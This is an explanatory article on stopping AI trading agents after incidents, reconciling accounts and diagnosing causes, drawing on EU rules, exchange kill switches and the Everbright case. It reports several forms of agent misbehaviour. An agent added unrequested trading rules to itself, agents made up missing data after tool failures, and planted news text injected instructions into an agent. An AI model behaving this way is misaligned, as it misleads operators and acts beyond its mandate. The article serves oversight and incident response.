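# Returning trading authority to an AI agent after an incident

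## What is trading authority, and what happens when an AI agent loses it?

An AI trading agent is a program in which an AI model chooses trades and sends orders through tools connected to a broker, an exchange or a wallet. Its trading authority is the range of trades it is both permitted and technically able to make, defined by account, instrument, order type, size and other limits. An incident occurs when the agent or its controls act in a way nobody intended, whether or not money is lost. The usual response is to remove some or all of the agent's authority. Someone must then decide whether, when and with what limits the agent may trade again.

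Few incidents with agents built on large language models have a detailed public record. Most knowledge about stopping and restarting automated trading comes from older rule-based systems and is recorded in exchange manuals and financial regulation. Research on language-model agents covers how to build them and how well they trade, usually in backtests (simulated runs over past prices). *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) mapped 185 studies, 80 of which tested systems that emit trades. Only 47 of those reported execution semantics, the assumptions about how an order turns into a fill (the execution of all or part of the order). After an incident, someone has to deal with the consequences of the fills.

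### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. Other software turns the text into actions. In *Vibe-Trading* (2026), a paper on agents for financial research, the loop has three parts, shown here in a slightly simplified notation:

$$c_t = H(q, h_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad (s_{t+1}, o_t) = W(s_t, a_t)$$

At each step $t$, a program called the harness, $H$, assembles a text $c_t$ from the task $q$ and the record $h_t$ of the agent's earlier actions and observations. The model, $\pi$, picks an action $a_t$, such as fetching data. The workspace, $W$, carries out the action, returns an observation $o_t$ (a result or an error) and moves from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$. The loop then repeats. For a trading agent, the actions include sending an order, and the state includes an account with money in it.

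*AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a working example, a personal agent that has run since August 2026 on a paper account, which uses live prices and simulated money. Its models are three versions of Anthropic's Claude, which it reaches over the internet. Its instructions include strategy files, each with a thesis (why the position exists), entry and exit rules, an authorization level and a status. Its memory is a set of text files that it writes itself. Its tools let it read market data and the portfolio, and propose orders. Any such agent also needs an account to trade in and credentials, the keys or tokens that identify the program to a broker.

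An "AI agent" can include parts that don't use AI. In AllPath, ordinary code checks the trading rules against live quotes every 15 to 60 minutes. The model talks with the operator, reviews the day and proposes changes to the rules.

### From decision to position

AllPath's sample strategy file has a rule to buy $8,000 of Nvidia shares if the account holds none and the price is below $205. Suppose an operator activates it and the price drops to $200, so $8,000 buys 40 shares.

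When the rule fires, the software puts the order in a queue with the trigger price and the text of the rule, because this strategy needs confirmation. The operator sees a card with the old price, the current price and an estimated share count. The order also has to pass a risk gate, which is code that caps the value of each order and the number of trades per day. It then goes to the broker, who runs further checks and sends it to an exchange. Once the exchange accepts it, it is a working order, meaning it can still execute. If the order has a price limit and only 25 shares are immediately available within that limit, the account then has a position of 25 shares and a working order for the remaining 15.

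The trade in the 25 shares can't be cancelled, so getting rid of them takes a new trade at a new price, but the order for the other 15 can still be cancelled. According to *Order Functionalities*, part of the client documentation of CME Group, the large American derivatives exchange, an accepted order can be cancelled because the client asks, the order expires, the connection drops, or exchange staff intervene. If the order has filled completely by the time a cancel request reaches it, CME rejects the request as "too late to cancel".

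Even the recorded time of an order can mislead a reviewer. Zhang and Li report that AllPath once displayed an order's submission time as its fill time, so the operator was wrong about the fill by 17 hours. An order approved after the market closes waits until the next open, and if the log does not record submission and fill separately, a reviewer cannot tell that the order is still waiting.

### How a language-model agent differs from a fixed-rule algorithm

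A fixed-rule algorithm given the same prices in the same state should send the same order. A language model may not, because it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and the software draws from those probabilities, as the tilde in the formula above indicates. Engineers can set a parameter called temperature to zero so that the software always takes the most probable piece. This should remove the chance element, but often does not. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, on exact repeats at temperature zero, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs roughly a quarter of the time and the smaller llama3.1-8b under a tenth of the time.

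In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) ran five models on financial tasks, 16 times per condition. At temperature zero, two small models produced identical output every time. A model with 120 billion parameters was consistent in 12.5% of runs, with a confidence interval from 3.5% to 36%. They cite work by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which traced most of the variation to batching. The computer processes many requests together, and the batch size slightly alters the arithmetic.

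These numbers can't be used to estimate how often a trading agent would buy on one run and sell on the next. Both studies compare pieces of text, and two answers in different words can contain the same order. Khatchadourian and Franco's tasks were document questions, client summaries and database queries, and the database queries stayed stable even with some randomness switched on. Still, one good run after an incident is weak evidence that the next will be good too.

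Part of the agent's state is also text that changes over time. When Zhang and Li froze the data, AllPath's memory held 141 lessons, 37 stock notes and 36 strategy notes, all written by the agent. During five weeks in which the nightly review could change trading rules without approval, the software applied 56 revisions. The agent had added 19 rules on its own, and the operator later removed 11 of them. Reinstalling last month's code therefore does not restore the agent as it was last month. Outside text is a further risk because a model may treat a sentence in a news item as an instruction, so AllPath wraps the material for its nightly review in markers.

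Most operators rent the model from a supplier, so its behaviour can also shift without any change on their side. Khatchadourian and Franco cite Anthropic's report of September 2025 that a wrongly compiled sampling routine had caused random anomalies in Claude, only at certain batch sizes. Material changes to an algorithm call for new testing, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates market supervision in the EU, defines them broadly. Its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) includes any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, such as replacing a third-party provider or retraining a machine-learning component. This definition is hard to apply when the supplier makes a change that the operator never hears about.

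### Layers of authority

An AI agent's trading authority starts as written instructions, in a prompt or strategy file, about what to trade and what to leave alone. These instructions influence the model but can't guarantee that it complies. The binding constraints are the agent's credentials and the limits that the firm, the broker, the clearing firm and the exchange enforce in code. Zhang and Li write that the gate is code, and "the agent cannot negotiate with it". Similarly, AllPath's software lets a nightly revision change a strategy's thesis and rules but rejects any revision that would change the authorization level, so the agent cannot give itself permission to trade autonomously.

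The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which practitioners call RTS 6, sets out how investment firms in the EU must test, limit, monitor and shut down their trading algorithms. It supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets.

The rules set out several separate layers of control. The firm must check every order for price, value, volume and number of messages. A broker that gives clients direct electronic access to a market must run its own checks on their orders, separate from the client's, and only the broker may change those limits. A clearing firm, which is financially responsible for the trades, sets its own position limits. For the firm's own checks, ESMA adds that a block a trader can override at the desk does not count as a hard block, and an instruction in an AI agent's prompt would not count either.

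Because different parties hold the layers, removing one leaves the others in place. An operator who tells the agent to stop has changed its mandate, but the agent's key still works. On the software vendor Trading Technologies' platform, a risk administrator can disable trading for a whole company, one user or one account. Cancelling working orders and stopping a running algorithm are separate actions in other windows. Someone in a hurry could easily do one of these and believe they had done all three.

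At CME, trading can be blocked at three levels: the session identifier under which a program sends messages, the execution firm, and the clearing firm. According to CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch*, a block at a higher level stops everything below it. Each block is independent, so lifting the clearing firm's block leaves any block on a session below it in place.

An agent can also lose a layer of authority by accident, including the authority to protect a position, and the loss can go unnoticed. For several days, all four of AllPath's live strategies had the status "draft", which excluded them from monitoring. Their stop-losses, the rules that sell when a price falls too far, were never armed, but every page displayed the strategies as normal.

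### Ways of stopping an agent

The common ways of halting an agent differ mostly in what happens to orders that have already left.

| Halt | New orders | Working orders |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing the process | None while the process is down | Stay in the market |
| Revoking credentials | Broker rejects anything sent with that key | Usually stay in the market |
| Close-only mode | Only orders that reduce a position | Depends on the system |
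| Kill switch | Blocked | Usually cancelled, with exceptions |
| Disconnection | None over that connection | Stay, unless the exchange cancels on disconnect |

None of the five closes a position. In the Nvidia example, the account keeps its 25 shares under all five, and under some it may still buy the other 15.

Pausing the process is the quickest and least thorough way to remove an agent's trading authority. AllPath's own code checks its stop-losses, so a pause turns off that protection as well as the buying. AllPath also runs under a supervisor, a program that restarts it after a failure, so if an operator kills the process by hand, it may be running again a moment later.

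Revoking the agent's credentials blocks new orders even if its process is still running somewhere. The agent also loses the ability to cancel orders it has already sent, so a person needs another way to access the account before the credentials are revoked. If a supplier operates the agent, ESMA expects the contract to let the firm suspend trading without the supplier's consent.

A full stop can trap the owner in a losing position, so close-only mode still allows orders that reduce one. AllPath applies the same principle to options, where its value caps never block a closing order. A close-only control has to count working orders as well as positions. Suppose the account holds 25 shares, an order to sell 25 is already working, and the agent sends another order to sell 25. Each order looks like a reduction, but if both fill, the account has sold 25 shares it does not own.

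A kill switch blocks new orders and usually cancels open ones. According to CME Group's *Kill Switch*, the switch cancels day orders and good-till orders (those that stay in force beyond the day), but not while a market is closed or in the last 30 seconds before it opens. It also does not cancel mass quotes, the bundles of buy and sell prices that market makers post, which can trade like any order. The switch therefore cancels less than the "all working orders" described in CME's overview. The block takes less than a second, but the cancellations may take longer.

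According to CME Group's *Message Impact*, CME also rejects a firm's own requests to cancel a single order or check its status while the kill switch is on. It still accepts broader commands, including one that cancels all of a firm's quotes and one that cancels all its orders in a market segment. So a firm that has used the switch may have an order left over from a closed market and be unable to check its status over the usual connection. On a separate client page, CME Group advises firms to confirm the status of orders with its command centre.

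Exchanges define "kill switch" differently. At the Cboe Futures Exchange in the United States, the switch rejects new orders and quotes, and cancelling open ones is optional, according to Cboe's *Kill Switch Control*.

In Europe, Article 12 of RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to cancel immediately, in an emergency, any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue it is connected to. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Read literally, Article 12 requires more than CME's switch provides alone, given the switch's limits with quotes and closed markets. Article 12 does not mention positions, but Article 14 requires a firm to have alternative arrangements for managing outstanding orders and positions, and to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading.

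Disconnecting an agent is the least reliable way to halt its trading. When CME's staff close the port of a disruptive session, working orders stay active unless the firm has enabled cancel-on-disconnect, according to CME Group's *About the Global Command Center (GCC)*. CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect* explains that this function does not cancel good-till orders, fails during periods when the market allows no cancellations, and does not act after an orderly logout. An agent that logs out normally can therefore leave more orders open than one that crashes. Cboe's version can also cancel good-till orders if the firm has chosen that setting, according to Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction*.

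### Why restarting is a separate decision

Suspicion of a fault is enough reason to stop an agent from trading. If the suspicion is wrong, the account will have missed some trades and gone unmanaged for a while, which can be expensive with a large position in a moving market. But waiting for proof would let a possibly faulty agent keep making trades that nobody can reverse.

Restarting the agent requires evidence of what the account holds, what went wrong, and whether the repair works. Without it, a restart exposes the account to the same fault again. The halt doesn't provide this evidence, because a week of good behavior behind a kill switch shows only that the agent's orders were blocked.

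Some rules and systems remove authority automatically but require a person to restore it. RTS 6 requires a throttle that automatically disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions, and the system stays off until a designated member of staff re-enables it. AllPath's control is milder. If the account falls too far from its peak, the agent's revisions to its own rules need human approval again until a person resets the control.

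Other halts can end without anyone deciding that the agent should trade again. Cboe's kill switch rejects orders until someone has it reset or the exchange restarts its system for the next trading segment. If the agent is still running after a restart, with a valid key and no other block in place, its next order goes through.

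## What does the account hold after the incident?

After an incident, the agent's own record of the account is unreliable, because the incident may have damaged that record too. The people in charge have to establish what the account holds by reconciliation, which means comparing the agent's records with those of the broker, exchange, clearing firm or blockchain and explaining every difference. A difference not yet explained is called a break.

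CortanaROI's *2026-05-06 power outage exposed full state-divergence cascade* (2026) is a first-hand account of how far a trading program's records can differ from its broker's. CortanaROI runs an automated options-trading program, which was then using a paper account at Interactive Brokers. A power cut took its computer down for about three hours while the account held 39 call options. During the outage, an order already waiting at the broker sold them at a profit. When the program came back, the broker reported a position of zero, but the local database still listed 39 open contracts and the dashboard displayed a profit of $9,321 on them. The operator corrected the database by hand, but about a minute later the program overwrote the correction with the old figures from its memory. To prevent further overwriting, the operator had to kill the program and disable the supervisor that kept restarting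 it.

The dashboard also had a "Cut" button for closing the position. Pressing it would have sent an order to sell 39 contracts that the account no longer held. The broker would have accepted the order, opening a short position, which loses money if the price rises.

### The legal duty to reconcile

Investment firms in the EU have a standing obligation to reconcile their trading records. Article 17 of RTS 6, as the European Commission adopted it in 2016, requires a firm to keep complete, accurate and consistent records of its trades and accounts. The firm must check its own electronic trading logs against what its trading venues, brokers, clearing members or central counterparties, and data providers or other business partners report about its outstanding orders and risk exposures. It must do this in real time where those parties provide the information in real time. It must also be able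 to calculate, in real time, its own outstanding exposure and that of its traders and clients.

ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2017), an answer to a question about the article, explains "reconcile" as comparing the firm's own reports of its trading with reports from external sources. The comparison is meant to catch discrepancies and malfunctions early. It is also meant to calculate the firm's true exposure, especially when the firm uses several systems or brokers, so that alerts go off before it breaches its position and loss limits.

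When a post-trade control is triggered, the article requires the firm to take "appropriate action", which may include adjusting or shutting down the algorithm. The firm has to decide for itself how large a difference is tolerable and whether an algorithm may run while a break is open, because the article specifies neither.

### The procedure

A firm that reconciles in real time already has most of the information it needs to determine what the account holds. Other firms have to reconcile by hand, and the order of the steps matters.

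1. Block new orders, both from the agent and from anything else that trades in the account. Stop every process that writes to the agent's records as well, or it may undo the corrections as CortanaROI's program did. Copy the records before anyone edits them. fyers-store's *Crash Recovery*, a short playbook for trading software, warns against deleting the local database in the middle of a recovery.

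2. Fix a cut-off time, including the time zone, and ask every source for the state of the account at that moment. If orders are still working, the holdings can change between one query and the next. A simple defence is to fetch the working orders twice, before and after fetching everything else. If the two lists differ, the account changed in between and the reviewer has to start again.

3. Fetch working orders, fills, positions and cash from outside records, using a login that the agent doesn't use. All four are necessary. A list of positions leaves out an order that has not executed yet, and the cash balance can reveal a fee or a wrong price that the share count would never show.

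4. Match the records order by order, using identifiers. Totals can agree by accident. If the agent's log lacks a purchase of 100 shares and also a sale of 100, the final position looks perfect and the log is wrong twice.

5. Explain each break with a record from outside, such as a fill report or a fee notice. "Probably a delay" is a guess until the delayed record arrives.

6. Have a second person confirm the result, starting from the outside records and not from the first person's spreadsheet.

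CortanaROI's account provides a small reason for the last step. The program had bought its options at 5.50 each. The operator's hand-written correction also listed an exit price of 5.50, next to a profit of $1,857.70. A position bought and sold at the same price makes no profit, so at least one of those entries was wrong. The operator then confirmed that the database listed no open trades and moved on. In a firm, Article 17 already assigns post-trade monitoring to the traders responsible for the algorithm and to the risk control function, so each could check the other's work.

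### A worked example

Suppose an agent starts the day with 1,000 shares. It sends an order to buy 500, gets no reply in time and records the purchase as failed. It also sends an order to sell 300 and records the sale as complete. After an incident, a reviewer compares the agent's record with the broker's.

| | Agent's record | Broker's record |
|---|---|---|
| Opening position | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Order to buy 500 | Failed: no change | Filled: +500 |
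| Order to sell 300 | Complete: −300 | 200 sold: −200 |
| Position now | 700 | 1,300 |
| Still for sale | 0 | 100 |

Two breaks explain the 600-share difference between the two positions: 500 shares from the purchase that went through and 100 from the unfilled part of the sale. Cash provides an independent check. If every trade was at $20 and there were no fees, the agent's record implies that cash rose by $6,000. The account actually paid $10,000 and received $4,000, so cash fell by $6,000. The $12,000 difference equals 600 shares at $20, and any other amount would have meant there was a third break to find.

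The account does not yet have a settled position either, because 100 shares are still for sale. If $H$ is the current holding and $B$ and $S$ are the quantities still working to buy and to sell, the final holding will be somewhere in the range

$$H - S \;\le\; H_{\text{final}} \;\le\; H + B$$

as long as nobody sends anything new. Here that is between 1,200 and 1,300. The reviewer can narrow it to a single number by cancelling the remaining order and waiting for the broker to confirm the cancellation.

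After an incident, the reviewer should change the record to match the account. Whether to trade to change the account is a separate decision, and correcting the agent's own memory is a separate task. An agent that restarts with its old record may retry the "failed" purchase, which would take the account from 1,300 shares to 1,800. Trading until the account matches the agent's expectations would also make things worse. In this example, the agent would sell 600 shares to get down to 700, and when the forgotten order for 100 filled, the account would hold 600, which nobody had intended. NexusFi's *Automated Trading Emergency Protocols*, a guide from an online community of traders, approvingly describes a strategy that trades this way after a reconnection, comparing its saved log with the broker's positions and sending orders to remove any difference. That may be reasonable after a dropped connection,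 if the log is sound.

### How the records come apart

A timeout means only that no answer came in time. The order may never have arrived, the broker may have rejected it and the rejection got lost, or it may have filled and the confirmation got lost. In the worked example, the purchase had gone through. The opposite happened to a trader in December 2022, according to NexusFi. His program hit its daily loss limit with 14 stock-index futures contracts open and sent a market order to close them. CME had put the market into a restricted state and rejected the order, but the program never received the rejection. A stop order already resting at the exchange closed the position instead. An order that times out should therefore be recorded as "unknown" until an outside record shows what happened to it.

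Partial fills cause errors when software stores a status word instead of quantities. Each fill report normally gives the quantity executed so far and the quantity remaining. An agent that had stored "200 sold, 100 remaining" would not have listed the sale as complete.

Duplicate orders mostly come from retries, and unique order identifiers are the main protection. The software attaches an identifier to each order before sending it. If the software times out and resends the order under the same identifier, a broker that enforces uniqueness rejects the second copy. If it generates a new identifier for each attempt, the broker sees two separate orders and fills both. Some brokers don't check for duplicates, so the operator has to test this in advance. With a language-model agent, the order software should assign one identifier to each decision to trade. If the model creates the identifier instead,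 it may respond to a repeated request after an error by placing another order for the same purchase under a new identifier.

Identifiers also have to be the same everywhere. In its messages, CortanaROI called one trade "Signal #238" and "Position #301", while the database listed it as trade 162. The operator found it hard to tell which trade anyone was talking about.

Even a correct record can go out of date, because brokers and exchanges sometimes correct the price or quantity of a fill hours later. In FIX, a message standard widely used in electronic trading, every fill has its own execution identifier, and a correction includes the identifier of the original fill. Software that ignores this reference may count the correction as a second fill.

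Exchanges can also cancel trades, though they seldom do. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16* compares several cases. After the US flash crash of May 2010, exchanges cancelled trades at least 60% away from a reference price. After the market maker Knight Capital malfunctioned in August 2012, the threshold was 30% from the opening price, and Knight had to keep the rest of its unwanted positions. After large errors by Fubon Securities in Taiwan and Mizuho Securities in Japan, both in 2005, exchanges cancelled no trades.

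An operator should therefore not count on a cancellation, but has to allow for one. Suppose an agent buys 500 shares at an absurd price and someone sells them an hour later at a normal price. If the exchange then cancels only the purchase, the account has sold 500 shares it never owned. It makes sense to reconcile the account right after the incident and again when the exchange's deadline for cancelling trades has passed.

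A drop copy helps with most of these problems. It is a second, read-only stream of execution reports that an exchange or broker sends over a separate connection, often to a risk department or clearing firm. If the agent's connection fails between an order and its confirmation, the confirmation can still arrive on the drop copy. A faulty agent can't corrupt the stream because it has no write access. However, a stream from the broker will repeat the broker's mistakes, and a drop copy of one connection leaves out orders sent over another. Small accounts rarely have a drop copy. NexusFi's substitute is to keep the broker's trading screen open next to the agent's platform and, when the two disagree, to trust the broker's screen and act through it.

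### Accounts on a blockchain

If the agent trades through a wallet on a public blockchain, the chain is the outside record. Anyone can read it, and usually no broker or exchange can correct or cancel a trade. The reviewer still needs two independent ways of reading the chain, because the service that reports balances to the wallet may be out of date. A block number is the natural cut-off because it identifies the same state of the ledger for everyone.

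A balance that includes transactions from recent blocks is provisional, because those transactions can sometimes still be reversed. On Ethereum, a transaction normally becomes final, meaning the network will not reverse it, after around a quarter of an hour. Bitcoin has no fixed point of finality. Reversal gets less likely with each new block, and many recipients wait for six blocks, or about an hour.

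Pending transactions are like working orders. Once the agent has signed and broadcast a transaction, stopping the agent does not recall it, and it may execute hours later when fees fall. On Ethereum, every transaction from an account carries a sequence number called a nonce, and the network accepts only one transaction for each number. To cancel a pending transaction, the owner sends a harmless one with the same nonce and a higher fee, which works only if it executes before the original. The nonce also protects against duplicates, as an order identifier does, but only if a retry reuses it. A retry with a new nonce can execute in addition to the original.

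A crypto wallet can have standing spending permissions, which have no close counterpart in an ordinary brokerage account. Before a trading contract can take tokens from a wallet, the owner has to approve it to spend up to some amount, and many applications ask for an unlimited amount. The approval stays in force after the trade and after the agent has stopped. A contract that the agent approved during the incident may therefore still be able to take tokens from a wallet whose balance looks right. The reviewer has to list these approvals and revoke any that are unnecessary. Each revocation is a transaction, and the contract can still spend until that transaction goes through.

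A broker can cancel an agent's access key, but the private key of an ordinary wallet works for as long as the wallet exists. If someone else may have a copy of the private key, the safe course is to move the assets to a new wallet.

### Positions nobody meant to take

Reconciliation establishes what the account holds, but not what it should hold. In the worked example, the 600-share difference between the two records is not the size of the unwanted position. If both orders were sensible, the account was meant to hold 1,200 shares, and it will once the last 100 sell. If the purchase itself was the error, 500 of the shares are unwanted. Someone has to judge which orders were sensible before anyone can say how many shares to sell.

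That person then has three options. Holding the position costs nothing today but leaves the account exposed to the price. Selling ends the exposure but makes the loss final, and a large sale pushes the price down. Hedging means taking an offsetting position in something else, such as index futures. It can be quicker than selling, but it leaves two positions to manage, and their gains and losses may not cancel out.

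In a firm, the decision belongs to someone with authority over the account's risk, with legal advice if the position is large enough to matter to other investors. The agent's developers can explain what happened, but they have an interest in a trade that makes the incident look small. The agent should not make the decision. Its record of the account is in doubt and its judgment may be too, and letting it trade out of the position would restore its authority before anyone had diagnosed the fault. Close-only mode doesn't solve this, because an agent with the record in the example would sell only 700 of the 1,300 shares if told to sell everything.

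In August 2013, Everbright Securities, a state-controlled Chinese brokerage, showed that even experienced people can get the decision badly wrong. Its conventional system, which had no language model, traded exchange-traded funds (ETFs) against the shares they held. On 16 August a fault made it send 23.4 billion yuan of unintended buy orders to the Shanghai exchange, and 7.27 billion yuan of them executed, according to the final ruling as reported in *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright* (Cai, 2013). The main share index rose 5.96% within three minutes. *内部控制与风险管理缺陷及其防控对策*, a Chinese teaching case by Zhang Qiang on defects in internal control, draws on the firm's own review and puts the trader's limit for the day at 80 million yuan, about one-ninetieth of what the system bought.

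Everbright could not sell the shares that day, because Chinese rules do not let investors sell shares on the day they buy them. Its two remaining options were to exchange shares for ETF units and sell those, or to sell index futures.

At 11:07, according to Zhang Qiang, the trader noticed the abnormal purchases, cancelled what he could, shut down the system that generated the orders and began selling futures. A standing department rule called for a hedge after a system fault. Between about 11:40 and 12:40, four managers agreed on a much larger hedge for the afternoon. The market reopened at 13:00, and by the exchange's timeline Everbright did not announce its error until 14:19. Over the whole day it sold 1.85 billion yuan of shares through ETFs and 7,130 futures contracts, according to Shine's *Everbright slapped with record fine* (2013). It had sold only about 250 of those contracts in the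 morning.

The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) found no market manipulation, Shine reports, because design flaws had caused the original purchases. But it found insider trading, because Everbright had hedged before telling the public why the market had moved. Zhang Qiang cites press reports that this finding covered only the afternoon's trades. The penalty was 523 million yuan, made up of the 87.2 million yuan the firm had earned on the hedges and a fine of five times that amount. Four managers received lifetime bans from the industry. The CSRC also banned the firm from trading on its own account, except in fixed-income securities, and did not say whether it would ever lift the ban, as CNNMoney's *China Everbright fined for insider trading* (2013) noted.

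One of the four, Yang Jianbo, who ran the trading unit, sued the regulator. He argued that a trading error is not inside information and that the later trades followed the unit's normal hedging strategy. A Beijing court ruled against him, Legal Business Online reported. His argument has some practical force, since leaving 7.27 billion yuan of unwanted shares unhedged was risky. But Everbright could have disclosed the error first. The exchange had been pressing the firm for an explanation since 11:07, and at 12:50 urged it again to make an announcement before the market reopened. The CSRC's spokesman, quoted by Cai, said Everbright should have halted trading until the public knew the real reason for the market's move.

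The ruling applies Chinese law to an error that moved a national index, and an agent with a few hundred surplus shares is unlikely to raise the same issue. For larger accounts, the right trade for the account may be illegal until the firm has disclosed its error. If its instructions don't mention disclosure, an agent told to reduce risk could place the same hedges as Everbright's managers, and place them faster.

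In the end, outsiders limited what Everbright could trade. Before the market opened on 19 August, the firm promised not to reduce its holding of the shares it had bought by mistake, and the exchange monitored its accounts to check that it didn't. The futures exchange barred it from opening new stock-index positions. According to the press reports in Zhang Qiang's case, investigators also found that Everbright's programmers had altered the trading system four times during the night after the error, possibly to shift the blame to a software supplier. A copy of the system taken before anyone changed it would have protected both the firm and the investigators.

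### Which breaks should stop a restart

NexusFi recommends a single software flag that starts as "not reconciled" and blocks every order until the broker's positions have been checked. This strict rule is right for positions and working orders, where it has little downside. If it applied to every cent in the account, a delayed fee adjustment could keep an agent switched off for days, leaving the positions it normally manages unattended.

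The likely cause of a break matters more than its size. One unexplained share is a worse sign than forty unexplained dollars, because small amounts of cash come and go through fees, interest and currency conversion, but a share arrives through a trade, a transfer or an event such as a stock split. If the share came from a trade, there is an order that nobody has matched, and there may be more.

A break should bar a restart if a working order could have caused it, if it involves something the agent will trade, or if it changes from one reconciliation to the next. An order that the broker lists but whose identifier is missing from the agent's log should also bar a restart, because another program or person may be using the agent's credentials. On a blockchain, the same applies to an unexplained outgoing transaction or spending approval of any amount.

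The operator can ring-fence a small break, isolating it so that the rest of the account can resume, if the largest possible loss is known and the agent cannot make the break bigger. Suppose the cash balance is $40 lower than the balance calculated from the fills, every order matches, and the broker says it is reviewing a fee. The operator can write off the $40 for now, lower the agent's cash limit by that amount, and assign one named person to resolve the break by a set date. If a holding is disputed, the operator can move it to an account the agent cannot access or block the agent from trading that instrument. If the $40 difference grows to $55 the next day, the explanation was wrong and the agent should stop again.

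## What caused the incident, and how certain must the diagnosis be?

Reconciliation shows which orders were wrong but not why the agent sent them. The next step is to find the root cause, the fault or combination of faults without which the incident would not have happened. Restarting or updating the agent destroys much of the evidence, so the reviewer has to collect it before anyone attempts a repair.

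### Evidence to preserve

Engineers can often reproduce a fault in conventional trading software from its code and its market data. An AI agent also acts on text, such as news, its own notes and messages from its operator, and that text may be different an hour later. Before a reset, someone should copy this text to storage the agent can't change.

| Evidence | What to save | What it helps to settle |
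|---|---|---|
| Orders | Requests, rejections, fills and cancellations, each with its own time | Which order began the incident |
| Market data | Prices as the agent received them, and the same prices from another source | Whether the agent acted on wrong data |
| Model | Exact version, temperature and other settings as sent to the supplier | Whether the model or its settings had changed |
| Instructions | System prompt, strategy files, tool descriptions | Whether the instructions arguably allowed the trade |
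| Retrieved text | Full text of news, web pages and emails, because a link may change | Whether someone planted an instruction |
| Tool calls | Inputs, results, errors and retries | Whether a tool failed or the agent misread it |
| Memory files | The latest copy from before the incident, and one from after | Whether the agent relied on a false note |
| Human messages | Chats, approvals and manual changes | Whether a person asked for the trade |

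Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, give a similar list and add the harness's logs and a record of recent changes to the harness. They also note that suppliers delete data. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some Anthropic and OpenAI customers had agreements under which the supplier normally stored nothing. An operator that keeps no log of its own may therefore have nothing to investigate.

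The copy should start well before the first bad order. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently and that the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later. If the agent keeps a memory, the text that led to the bad order could be a note it wrote three weeks earlier.

Logging software can be faulty too. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on synthetic financial tasks. For Anthropic's models, the log listed a temperature of zero, but the program had never sent that setting. Where an agent's decision varied between runs and needed explaining, the program had also rewritten the logs and left the tool results blank, so nobody could check what the agent had seen.

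The saved files also need to be organized and linked. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), a study of agents that develop trading strategies, gave a language model 44 run records to audit. When the files were arranged by stage and linked to one another, the model found all the required evidence and the replay worked for all 44 runs. When the same files were unsorted, it found 43% of the evidence and the replay worked for none. A trading agent's records need to link each order to the decision behind it, and each decision to the text the model had read.

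### Kinds of cause

Suppose an agent holds 400 shares that traded at $50 yesterday. This morning its notes give the price as $5. It has also read a news item calling the company "finished", and its strategy file contains an instruction to sell "if the thesis no longer holds". The agent sells all 400 shares, which nobody wanted it to do.

Several explanations fit. The price tool's code may have misplaced a decimal point, or the data supplier may have sent a wrong price. The model may have made a bad decision from adequate information. The instruction is ambiguous because it doesn't define when a thesis stops holding. Someone may have planted the news item to make trading agents sell. If the price really had fallen by 90%, the agent may have worked as designed, but in market conditions its designers hadn't planned for. If the risk gate should have stopped a sale after such a price move, that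 control also failed, whatever the agent's reason for selling.

Each of these needs a different repair, and some are easy to confuse. For example, a code fault can look like a decision by the model. In Khatchadourian's experiments, when the program could not read the model's answer, it filled in the last option on the list and logged it the same way as a real decision. A trading agent with the same flaw could record a "sell" that its model never chose.

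A model error can look like bad data. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that after a tool failed, agents sometimes made up the missing value or gave a false excuse for not having it. This happened 10% to 25% of the time, depending on the prompt, and mostly when the tool's response gave no sign of the failure. So the reviewer should check whether the price tool ever returned $5. If it returned nothing, the model made the price up, and the tool contributed by failing without an error message.

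One incident can have several causes. Ezell and colleagues sort them into system factors (such as training, prompts and the harness), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the available information) and cognitive errors (failures to notice, understand, decide or act). If a planted news item triggers a sale, the harness failed to filter the text (a system factor), a website carried it (a contextual factor), and the model treated it as an instruction (a cognitive error). Finding all three is useful because different people can repair each one.

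### Replay with one element changed

A replay runs the agent again on the recorded inputs of the incident, without access to the market. By changing one element at a time, the reviewer can see which ones affected the outcome. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that can force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the text the model has read or swap the model, and then let the agent continue. The same method works for the 400 shares.

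| Suspected cause | Change in the replay | Result that supports the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Keep the model's recorded answers and rerun only the surrounding code | The wrong order or price appears again |
| Data | Supply the correct price | The agent stops selling |
| Model error | Keep every input and swap the model | The other model rarely sells |
| Ambiguous instruction | Define when the thesis fails | The agent stops selling |
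| Hostile text | Replace the news item with neutral text | The agent stops selling |
| Changed market | Supply prices from an ordinary day | The agent trades normally, and the incident's prices were correct |
| Failed control | Send the recorded order to an offline copy of the risk gate | The gate lets it through |

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, built software that returns an agent to a chosen point in its run. The software restarts the agent, checks that each request matches the record, and replies with the recorded result. At the chosen point, it makes a change and lets the model run live. For a trading agent, the broker must still be simulated.

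Before changing anything, the reviewer should check that the replay reproduces the original run. Agreement among repeated replays is a poor check, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) found in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment and restored each one five times, using a scripted agent with no language model. The five copies always agreed. But when tools failed at random 20% of the time, the copies differed from the original run in 20 of the 24 states, because the saved state left out the random-number generator's position. Saving and restoring that position removed every difference.

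The test should also change only the suspected cause. Replacing the news item with neutral text of the same length is better than deleting it, because deletion would shorten the text the model reads, which might alter its behaviour. The account also has to be restored to its state before the error. Otherwise, the agent could read the correct price but find its shares already gone, a situation that never occurred.

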